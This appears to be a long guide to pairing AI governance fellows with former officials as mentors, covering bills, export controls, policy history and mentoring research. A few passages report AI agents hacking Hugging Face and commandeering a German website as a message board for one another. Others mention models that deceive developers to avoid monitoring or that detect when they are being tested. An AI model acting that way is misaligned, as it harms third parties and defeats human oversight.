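| Company policy staff | How a compliance team reads a draft law | Seeing the law as their employer did |

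Commenting on a proposed federal rule is one of the easier skills to pass on. A US agency has to respond to significant comments, and a court can throw out the rule if it doesn't. A former regulator can show a fellow that the agency's lawyers have to answer a comment with data and replacement wording for a particular paragraph, but not a page on the dangers of AI. Policy work also continues after a law passes. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its 2025 frontier AI law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

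Standards bodies get much less attention than legislatures, but they often decide what a law requires in practice. Their committees work slowly and by consensus, so the people who volunteer to write the first draft have a lot of influence. A mentor who has sat on one of these committees can tell a fellow which one matters and whether an outsider can join it.

Cybersecurity officials know how to get competitors to warn each other about attacks. The CATS Act, a 2026 bill, would remove antitrust barriers to sharing information about AI threats. The Office of Sen. Banks (2026) published endorsements from Google and a group that shares security warnings among health organizations. A sponsor can more easily persuade colleagues to back a bill by showing support from both an AI developer and the hospitals that attackers target.

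### From an idea to a bill

An idea for a law usually changes a great deal in drafting. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill written in response directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This is far less than the employees wanted, but it gives a named office a task it can start.

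Definitions decide whom a law covers. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, begins by defining at least a dozen terms, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares some of them with state laws and finds three differences that a newcomer could easily miss:

- The draft covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A small company that trained a very powerful model would fall outside it entirely.
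- It does not require the deaths or damage in a "catastrophic risk" to come from a single incident, so many smaller harms might add up to one.
- A "critical safety incident" need not cause actual harm, but the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring.

Legislative staff learn to test such definitions on awkward cases. The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a statute that treats anyone who substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. An aide would ask whether a university laboratory that adjusts a downloaded model takes on the same duties as the company that built it.

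A well-written bill also needs supporters. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Much of the dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

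Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with three House members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). This version would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to a supportive essay from the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping preemption may have won some supporters and lost others, and an experienced aide would have counted both beforehand.

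Procedure can matter as much as support. In 2025, senators wanted to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, such a bill can't include measures that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate later removed it by 99 to 1, so the redrafting did not make up for a lack of votes. Legislators also commonly attach measures to bills that Congress has to pass. In March 2026, Senator Adam Schiff was considering using the annual defense bill to pass limits on military AI, according to an Axios report reproduced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).

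### How a license is enforced

Export control administrators decide whether a company may sell sensitive goods abroad. At the US Commerce Department, staff check an item's technical details against a control list, then ask other departments about the buyer and the intended use. They can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. After a sale, someone has to verify whether the goods are still where the buyer said they would be.

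Export control administrators know how companies respond to numerical limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. A year later the government extended the rule to cover the A800. When a fellow proposes a threshold, a mentor who worked on such rules will immediately ask what product a company would design to stay just below it.

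In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Anyone proposing licenses for AI models should expect similar disputes about what happened after approval. The fellow can ask the mentor how soon someone would notice if a developer changed an approved model, and who that would be.

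### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology policy specialists often explain their caution with a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change how it develops cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission from the early days of motoring that considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. By the time governments know the harm, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

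The EU ran into the first half of this dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal was mainly a list of risky uses. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators scrambled to cover generative models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

People cite the Collingridge dilemma to argue both for waiting and for acting early, but it doesn't settle which is better. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they learned more. A fellow can apply this by asking the mentor how the government would find out that a proposed rule is wrong and how long it would take to change it.

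### Section 230, encryption and the GDPR

Section 230 protects online services in the United States from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996 in response to a New York court ruling that held the service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Supporters say the law let American internet companies grow, while critics say it left them little reason to deal with harassment and fraud. Both could be right, and no one can observe what would have happened without the law.

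An early rule can be hard to change. Congress made its first major exception to Section 230, for sex trafficking, in 2018. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the new offense that came with it only once.

Many engineers concluded from the encryption disputes that governments should not try to control software. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held copies of the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep the encryption but defeat the government's access. Export rules also pushed companies to ship weak encryption abroad. The government relaxed these rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which left them open to attack.

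This experience applies well to AI models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. It applies less well to training a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, whereas two people could write strong encryption at home in 1993.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. The Commission proposed it in 2012, and companies had to comply from May 2018. Critics say that strict rules favor big companies, and there is some evidence that the law hurt small ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimates that the law caused about a third of apps to leave Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have relied on data they shouldn't have had. Supporters point out that many other countries copied the law.

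A third lesson concerns staffing. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so one national regulator led many of the biggest cases, and some took years. A mentor who worked on these cases will ask a fellow how many investigators a new AI regulator would have before asking how large its fines would be.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

The history of internet policy gives good reasons to distrust early alarm. In 1995 *Time* ran a cover story about online pornography that relied on a badly flawed student study. Congress passed restrictions on indecent material online the next year, and the Supreme Court struck most of them down in 1997. Someone who remembers this will want to see real victims before supporting a new law.

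Waiting for more evidence works only if the evidence reaches the public. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists incidents including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by OpenAI agents. In May, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board for each other. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks without disclosing it, and Reuters reported it only in September. A mentor who said in August that there was too little evidence would have been relying on what companies had chosen to reveal.

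Senator Schiff draws the opposite lesson from the same era in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves. People who lived through the internet era thus disagree about its lessons, though Schiff's argument doesn't prove that early rules would have worked better.

Mentees should adjust this instinct by supporting duties now to report incidents, including near misses, and asking for evidence of harm before supporting most other restrictions. The exception is irreversible harm, because evidence of it would come too late.

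### Regulating uses, not the technology

The case for regulating uses of AI is that the same model can write a poem or reject a loan application, and only the second needs a rule. Regulators already know about loans, medicines and cars. The Great American AI Act partly followed this division. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it left alone most state laws on uses of AI, such as those on companion chatbots, but covered how developers build models.

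The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't part of a product that a loan or medicines regulator could have overseen. Some of the most serious risks also arise outside products, during training and testing or when a company uses a new model for its own AI research. A law that regulates AI by how it is used covers these risks only if it counts internal research as a use.

Rules on uses don't always take effect sooner, either. The EU's duties for high-risk uses depend on detailed technical standards, which were late. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which cover the technology itself, began in August 2025. A mentor's preference for regulating uses therefore makes sense for loans and hiring, but much less sense for risks that arise inside an AI company.

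### Discounting what companies say

Mentors from the platform era have often seen a company ask for regulation and then lobby against the details. AI companies give them new reasons to be suspicious. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected.

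The leaked draft is good evidence of how companies write bills, but not of whether their warnings are true. A company can be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that suits its business. More than 1,300 employees from several competing companies signed the July statement on pacing AI development. They could all be wrong, but they probably didn't sign it to help one company capture its regulator.

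Most US voters don't share the mentors' suspicion. In a poll covered in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Voters' trust matters for winning votes, but they mostly can't check the claims either. When a mentor writes "hype" beside a company's warning, the fellow should look for the same finding from someone with no financial stake in it. The fellow should also ask, as the mentor would, who gains from each clause of any draft text the company offers.

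### Expecting years between a technology and its rules

The GDPR took six years to go from proposal to application, and the United States still has no comparable federal privacy law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

However, parts of the process can move quickly. The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill. Even the enthusiastic *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that speed as surprising, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. In 2024 Congress took about seven weeks from introduction to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement. Export controls can be faster still, because they are largely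 exempt from the usual public comment process. Much of the 2022 chip rule took effect within two weeks.

States are another route. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to limit AI systems' self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns.

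A fellow who hears "this will take years" should ask whether the mentor means writing the bill, passing it, putting its duties into effect or enforcing them. The estimate may be right for enforcement but wrong for the three earlier stages.

### The case for the old instincts

The best argument for these instincts is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It separates making a capable model, building useful products from it, and getting people and organizations to use them. The first step can be fast while the last stays slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories, for example, took a long time to redesign around electricity. Good test results can also hide problems. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

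If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most harm will come from particular uses of AI, and governments will have time to notice and respond. They want to make society more resilient, for example by improving defenses against hacking. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers, partly because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Their essay favors policies that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, over simply waiting. In late 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario depicts fast AI progress. Both groups supported transparency and audits, and warned that governments should watch for AI rapidly improving itself in secret. They also agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

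As Todd noted, AI's rapid progress has had little effect on employment or GDP so far, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

### The case against them

People who expect rapid gains reply that the most dangerous use of AI needs hardly any adoption. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade hospitals or redesign factories. If models then help build better models, the company's abilities could grow very quickly while most of the economy looks the same.

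In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development work. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because of AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third.

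This evidence doesn't prove that progress will get out of control. METR's estimate covers only one company, and a pace that doubles once may not double again. Christiano's figure is a personal judgment, and it implies a two-thirds chance that superintelligence won't arrive within the year. But it is hard to defend a policy that has a one-in-three chance of disaster.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the important changes will happen inside AI companies or in the rest of the economy. Makrehchi suggests checking whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. A mentor and a fellow who disagree could write down what they would count as a yes to either question, then check at the end of the fellowship whether it has happened.

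### Three bills and a European postponement

All three main federal bills of late 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
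| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government standards before internal or external use |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress | None described | None described | CAISI can require them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its emergency halt orders would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

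Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably like the FRONTIER Act best, because it produces information without telling developers what to build. They might object to the MONITOR Act as a licensing system that favors big companies, and to the SAFE AI Act's limits on progress. They would find it harder to reject evaluators inside companies, who could spot the secret self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to watch for.

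Someone who expects rapid gains would prefer the SAFE AI Act because it covers a company's internal use of a model, while approval before release comes late if the danger begins in the laboratory. But if the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. By Christiano's estimate, there is at least a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive before then.

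There is also a dispute about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of independent verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, objects that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. The markup seems right about speed, but only if CAISI gets enough staff.

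An amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than necessary, which gave an advantage to those that had bet on a postponement.

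Neither side of the argument about AI progress has much reason to be upset by this delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's readers can say that rules without standards would have cost a lot and achieved little, while people worried about superintelligence care more about the duties for general-purpose models. The delay will probably hurt people whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly in the meantime. A privacy specialist would probably notice them first, which is a good reason to recruit one as a mentor.

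### One memo, marked twice

Suppose a newcomer writes this paragraph about the SAFE AI Act:

> AI is advancing rapidly, and the bill would leave the public unprotected for 18 months. Congress should cut the delay to six months. CAISI could then test every frontier model, and any model that failed would stay off the market.

The fellow sends it to a former legislative aide and an AI researcher. Their comments here are invented but use the facts above.

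| The memo | Legislative aide | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is advancing rapidly" | Every memo starts like this. Cut it. | How fast, according to whom, and when did they measure it? |
| "unprotected for 18 months" | Wrong. Halt orders start almost at once, and state laws still apply. | The worst gap is inside the companies, before release. |
| "Congress should cut the delay to six months" | Whose office, and which line of the draft? Send them text. | Six months for which measure? They aren't equally ready. |
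| "CAISI could then test every frontier model" | With whose money? | Some models can tell that they're being tested. |
| "stay off the market" | How does a company appeal? | A model can do damage without being for sale. |

The aide's comment about the office is urgent. The sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. Beyer said in November that they were still seeking input from experts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed expires then. Staff will probably revise the text before anyone introduces it in the new Congress, so a page of suggestions in December could influence the bill more than a polished report in April.

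The aide also knows why a short deadline can fail. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks gave the responsible agency 42 months to finish its rule, and the agency still missed the deadline. A bill can authorize money for CAISI, but Congress provides it through separate spending bills. With a six-month deadline and no staff, CAISI might produce weak standards that companies challenge in court, or no standards at all.

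The researcher worries about what happens in the meantime. If five developers each release a major model every four months:

5 developers × (18 ÷ 4) releases ≈ 22 models

About 22 models would come out before the main measures began, not counting any that companies only use internally. Any compute limit written on the first day would also be badly out of date by the end of the delay. But the researcher doubts that good tests for every danger will exist within six months, so shortening the delay for every measure wouldn't solve the problem either.

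Read together, the comments suggest giving each measure its own start date:

| Measure | Suggested start | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt orders | At once, much as in the draft | An official with the authority to decide |
| Reports of incidents and of new models in internal use | 60 days | A form and a secure inbox |
| Evaluators' access to internal models | 6 months | Staff, security checks and a place to work |
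| Binding safety standards | 18 months, with temporary ones allowed sooner | Reliable tests and public comment |

These dates are suggestions, and both mentors should challenge them. A faster schedule has some precedent. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up an AI testing program. The bill never became law, so nobody knows whether the department could have met that deadline.

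The fellow can now replace the paragraph:

> Incident reporting does not depend on new safety standards, so it should not wait 18 months for them. We suggest adding: "Section __ shall take effect 60 days after the date of enactment of this Act." Evaluators should have access to models in internal use after six months.

The aide would still ask for the section number, and the researcher would want "incident" to include failed attempts. If the sponsors will accept only one change, the fellow should ask for the 60-day reporting date. It would cost the government little, and the first year of reports would help Congress decide whether the other measures can wait.

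## Running the mentorship and finding out whether it works

The legislative aide and the AI researcher caught different mistakes in the memo on the SAFE AI Act. A fellow needs both kinds of reader before the memo is nearly finished. The arrangement below pairs an outside mentor with a second reader who works on AI every day and knows what current models can do. The fellow's main supervisor can often be the second reader. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement, though existing fellowships already use several parts of it.

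### Twelve weeks with two advisers

The plan fits the calendar at IAPS, where fellows spend two weeks together in Washington, then ten weeks on their projects, and present their work in the last week.

| Week | Fellow | Outside mentor | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meets both advisers together | Says what they know and don't know (45 min) | Does the same (45 min) |
| 2 | Writes half a page on the question, who will decide it and when | Says whether that office could act on an answer (30 min) | Says whether the question assumes an outdated picture of AI (30 min) |
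| 4 | Writes a one-page outline | Comments (30 min) | Comments (30 min) |
| 6 | Writes one analogy check, on the main recommendation | Supplies the history (1 hour) | Corrects what it says about AI (30 min) |
| 8 | Sends a full draft | Writes comments, then meets the fellow (2 hours) | Checks every claim about AI (1.5 hours) |
| 10 | Sends a revised draft | Plays the official whom the memo has to persuade (1 hour) | Rechecks claims against any new models (30 min) |
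| 12 | Presents the work | Reviews which advice helped (1 hour) | Does the same (30 min) |

This takes the mentor about seven hours and the second reader about five.

At the first meeting, the mentor should be blunt about the limits of their knowledge. A former negotiator might say, "I know how a delegation gets its instructions and why the lawyers will object to your second paragraph. I have never tested a model, so you shouldn't rely on my predictions about what AI will do in 2029."

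The half page in week 2 matters more than the draft in week 8. Several MATS mentors already let fellows try out projects in the first week and choose one in the second.

The fellow writes only one analogy check because writing one for every comparison would become form-filling. By week 6, the fellow has a recommendation to test and still has time to change it.

The wording of a request for comments also matters. *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input* describes a field experiment with 27,432 workplace comments and two laboratory studies. People asked for "advice" wrote more concrete and usable comments than people asked for "feedback", apparently because they thought more about what the other person could do next. A fellow can therefore ask, "What would you advise me to change before this goes to the committee?"

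### When the two advisers disagree

A fellow who tries to please both advisers will probably write a vague memo. Staff should therefore say in week 1 who decides what:

- The second reader decides what the memo may claim about AI.
- The mentor decides how to present the memo to a particular office.
- The fellow decides what to recommend, and notes any serious objection from either adviser.
- The main supervisor decides whether the memo is good enough to publish.

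Suppose the mentor wants to cut a sentence about models that recognize when someone is testing them, because a busy official will find it bizarre. The second reader wants to keep it because it is true and the recommendation depends on it. The fellow should keep the sentence, but the mentor is probably right about the official, so the fellow should also add an example from a government testing body and move the sentence off the first page.

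A mentor who is also the main supervisor should still leave claims about AI to the second reader.

### Why newcomers defer to former officials

Fellows have a practical reason to agree with their mentors. The hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research learned more from a trusted colleague's endorsement than from credentials, interviews or publications. A fellow who hopes for such an endorsement will be reluctant to tell a mentor, such as a former ambassador, that she is wrong about AI.

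Rank also influences people who have nothing to gain. Sociologists call this status generalization. *Bridging the Gap* (Oldmeadow, Collett and Little, 2008) reviews the early evidence, in which people with a higher military rank or more education had more influence over a group's decisions, even when rank and education were irrelevant to the task.

Even a made-up rank can affect how much influence people have. Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, randomly gave 100 women students high or low standing on a characteristic invented for the experiment. That standing affected their influence on one problem-solving task, and the effect carried over to another, though its size depended on which task came first.

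Belonging to the same group can strengthen the effect. Oldmeadow and colleagues found that a partner who was good at something irrelevant to the task influenced students more if the partner belonged to their group. Group membership made no difference when the partner was good at the task itself. A program that makes a former official feel like one of the cohort may therefore make fellows more likely to believe that official's views on AI. The experiments used students and short tasks, so this is only a guess about fellowships.

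*Theoretical assumptions of status characteristics theory* (Berger et al., 1977) gives a reason for the blunt statement in week 1. According to the theory, people take status as a sign of competence unless something explicitly shows that the status is irrelevant to the task.

Experiments on advice partly support this. Typically, people estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate and then revise their own. On average they move about 39% of the way toward the adviser's estimate, and about 48% if they think the adviser is good. Their opinion of the adviser affects how far they move more than the accuracy of the advice does. If both estimates are equally good, people should move 50% of the way, so most of them move too little. But nearly all of these exchanges were anonymous and took place on computers, and a fellow may find it much harder to ignore a mentor in person.

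### Making disagreement easier

A few words from a senior person can make a large difference to whether junior people speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. They had learned to burn tissue before cutting it, but the senior surgeon deliberately told them to cut without burning it first. The surgeon had encouraged some students with phrases such as "Your opinion is important," and had told others things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the other group.

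The trial was small, and the students had a clear rule to point to, which fellows seldom have. Still, encouragement costs a mentor nothing. These phrases may help:

- **Mentor:** "Which of my comments did you reject, and why?"
- **Mentor:** "I'm guessing now, so check this with your second reader."
- **Fellow:** "I followed your comment about the lawyers but not the one about timing. Can I explain?"
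- **Fellow:** "Would you give the same advice if a model could do this by next summer?"
- **Fellow:** "We tried this on a current model and got a different result. Can I show you?"

Surgical residents who doubt a supervisor's decision mostly express the doubt by asking a question. This is polite, but the supervisor can easily miss the doubt, so a fellow whose question gets no real answer should say plainly that they disagree.

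Routines help people who would never use such phrases. The two advisers can each send comments on the draft before seeing the other's. The fellow can then list every comment, mark it "accepted" or "rejected", and give a reason. If no comments are marked "rejected" in week 8, that is a warning, because two people from different fields are unlikely to be right about everything.

Mentors can also use the reference to reward disagreement. Employers told MATS Research that they wanted structured evaluations from mentors, covering independence among other things, because ordinary academic references praise everybody. A mentor can promise in week 1 that the reference will describe one occasion when the fellow rejected advice for a good reason.

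### Dismissing people who lack the vocabulary

Some fellows make the opposite mistake. A former inspector asks, "How do you know the machine they showed you is the one they're using?" The fellow hears "machine", concludes that the inspector doesn't understand AI and moves on. But the inspector is asking how to tell whether the company runs the same model that evaluators tested, and that is a serious problem for any AI agreement.

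People judge expertise partly by how similar the expert is to them. *Epistemic spillovers* reports that learning about other people's politics makes it harder to judge and use their skill at things unrelated to politics. AI governance has its own shared views and jargon, and a newcomer who has just learned them may be especially quick to judge competence by them.

Before rejecting a mentor's comment, the fellow should rewrite it in AI governance terms and ask whether it would be a good comment if it came from a researcher at an AI company. If the fellow can't tell, the second reader probably can. A mentor can learn the vocabulary in an afternoon, but the fellow can't gain 20 years of experience with inspections that quickly.

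A mentor's mistakes about AI matter when they change the advice. Saying "algorithm" instead of "model" is only a wrong word choice, but a mentor who thinks a company can recall a model that people have already downloaded will give bad advice about releasing it.

### Signs of trouble

In *The Scientific Evidence Base for Mentoring*, the psychologist Lillian Eby lists problems that people report with their mentors, including mismatches, neglect, manipulation and a lack of expertise. Minor problems are more common than serious ones, and mismatches are more common near the start. Bad experiences predict strain better than good ones do, so staff should ask about problems by week 3 instead of waiting for a final survey.

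| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Every memo proposes the mentor's old institution | The fellow drafts a version that gives the job to a different body, and compares the two |
| Nobody has checked the technical claims | The second reader initials and dates each one before the memo goes to anyone else |
| Introductions have replaced comments | The mentor comments on a draft before making another introduction |
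| Meetings turn into reminiscence | The fellow sends one page and two questions the day before, and they start with those |
| The mentor's picture of AI is a year old | The mentor repeats familiar tasks on a current model, with the second reader present |

Mentors can steer fellows toward recommending the kind of institution the mentor used to work for, and staff need to compare several memos to notice it. One fellow who recommends an inspectorate may be right, but if four out of five in a former inspector's group recommend one, the mentor's influence is the most likely explanation. Staff should compare the group's recommendations in week 6, while the fellows can still change them.

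Fellows can find it hard to complain about too many introductions, because they enjoy them and the introductions look like progress. But a fellow who has met six officials and received no written comments since week 4 will probably show those officials a weak memo.

A mentor's reminiscence about a failed negotiation is useful if the fellow can name something in the draft to change because of it. If two meetings in a row end without the fellow naming a change, someone should point that out.

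A member of staff should usually be the one to raise problems with a mentor, because the fellow may need a reference from that mentor. At IAPS, for example, fellows have weekly coaching from a coordinator who isn't their mentor. If the problem continues after two more meetings, the program should find the fellow another adviser and perhaps offer the mentor a speaking role.

### What research on mentoring finds

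Mentoring in general seems to help a little. Eby, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *Does Mentoring Matter?*, combined studies that compared people who had a mentor with people who didn't, among young people, students and workers. The differences mostly favored those with mentors but were generally small, though larger for students and workers than in youth programs. Eby gives the sizes as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and .10 counts as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large:

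| Outcome | Correlation with having a mentor |
|---|---|
| Attitudes, such as satisfaction and commitment | .16 to .19 |
| Behavior, such as performance and skills learned | .07 to .20 |
| Motivation | .11 to .14 |
| Relationships with others | .12 |
| Career success | .05 to .11 |
| Health, such as stress | .04 to .08 |

A correlation of .10 corresponds roughly to 55 of every 100 people with mentors doing better than average, compared with 45 of every 100 without. People with mentors were more likely to say they intended to stay in their organizations, but they didn't stay longer.

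Results for students look slightly better. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites correlations of .19 with academic success, .14 with motivation and −.11 with dropping out. *Career benefits associated with mentoring for protégeé* (2004) found only small effects on objective career outcomes such as pay.

The quality of the relationship matters more than having a mentor, at least according to the people being mentored. Eby, Allen and colleagues (2012), in *An Interdisciplinary Meta-Analysis of the Potential Antecedents, Correlates, and Consequences*, combined 173 samples totaling 40,737 people. Those who shared their mentors' attitudes, values and personality rated the mentoring higher, with correlations from .38 to .59. Most of the studies collected each participant's data from that person alone, at one time, so someone in a good mood could have rated everything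 highly. Outside mentors may get lower ratings just because they think differently from the fellows, which is part of the reason for recruiting them.

None of these correlations shows that mentoring caused the difference. Ambitious people look for mentors, and mentors choose promising people, so the people who were mentored might have done just as well without it. Random assignment solves this problem, but only 5.5% of the studies covered in *Mentorship interventions in postgraduate medical and STEM settings* used it.

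*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* reports one of the clearest experiments, which followed 591 new sales agents in 52 training groups at American call centers in 2019. In some groups, a lottery among all the agents decided who got a mentor. In others, the lottery included only agents who had volunteered. Mentors were experienced colleagues who met the new agents for 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

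When everyone entered the lottery, agents with mentors brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than agents without. About 45% of the benefit lasted through their first six months. When agents could opt out, mentoring had no effect on those who volunteered. The 17% who opted out sold much less than volunteers without mentors, and the agents most likely to opt out benefited most when the program was mandatory. Self-selection explained about a third of the gap between the two versions of the program. Agents may also have taken the mandatory version more seriously, since they were more likely to meet their mentors.

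If the company had only compared volunteers who had mentors with everyone who opted out, mentoring would have looked very effective, because the volunteers were already better at selling. Fellowships make this mistake when they compare fellows who sought out a former official with those who didn't.

Selling television subscriptions is very different from drafting AI policy, and the mentors in the experiment did the same job as the people they advised. But the experiment is still a good reason to schedule the outside mentor's sessions for every fellow, because those who would skip an optional session may be the ones who need it.

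### Why one cohort proves little

Suppose a program assigns its 45 fellows by lottery, 23 to former officials and 22 to mentors from AI governance. A year later it counts how many have policy jobs. If about 60% of all fellows find one, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/23 + 1/22)) ≈ 0.29, or 29 percentage points

Suppose that 16 of the 23 fellows mentored by former officials (70%) find jobs, compared with 11 of the other 22 (50%). Despite the 20-point gap, the program would have learned almost nothing about which mentors are better, because the data would fit anything from a 9-point disadvantage to a 48-point advantage for fellows mentored by former officials.

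More cohorts help slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many fellows:

| Cohorts of 45 | Fellows | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 29 points |
| 4 | 180 | 14 points |
| 8 | 360 | 10 points |
| 16 | 720 | 7 points |

A program would need about 700 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70%. With one cohort a year, that would take 16 years, and by then the mentors, the models and the job market would all have changed.

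### Better measures than job counts

Most programs ask participants whether the mentoring helped. *The role of mentoring in academic career progression* describes a British scheme for medical researchers that did this. Of those who replied, 59% saw a positive effect on their careers and 35% saw none. Only 147 of the 227 people in the scheme replied, and if none of the others benefited, the share who did would be about 38%. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how the participants' careers would have gone without a mentor.

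A blind comparison of drafts can show more, and much sooner:

1. Each fellow writes two short memos, a few weeks apart.
2. A lottery decides which memo goes to a former official for comments and which goes to a mentor from AI governance.
3. The fellow revises both memos.
4. Raters score all four versions out of ten, without knowing who wrote or commented on them or which version came first.
5. Staff compare how much each memo improved.

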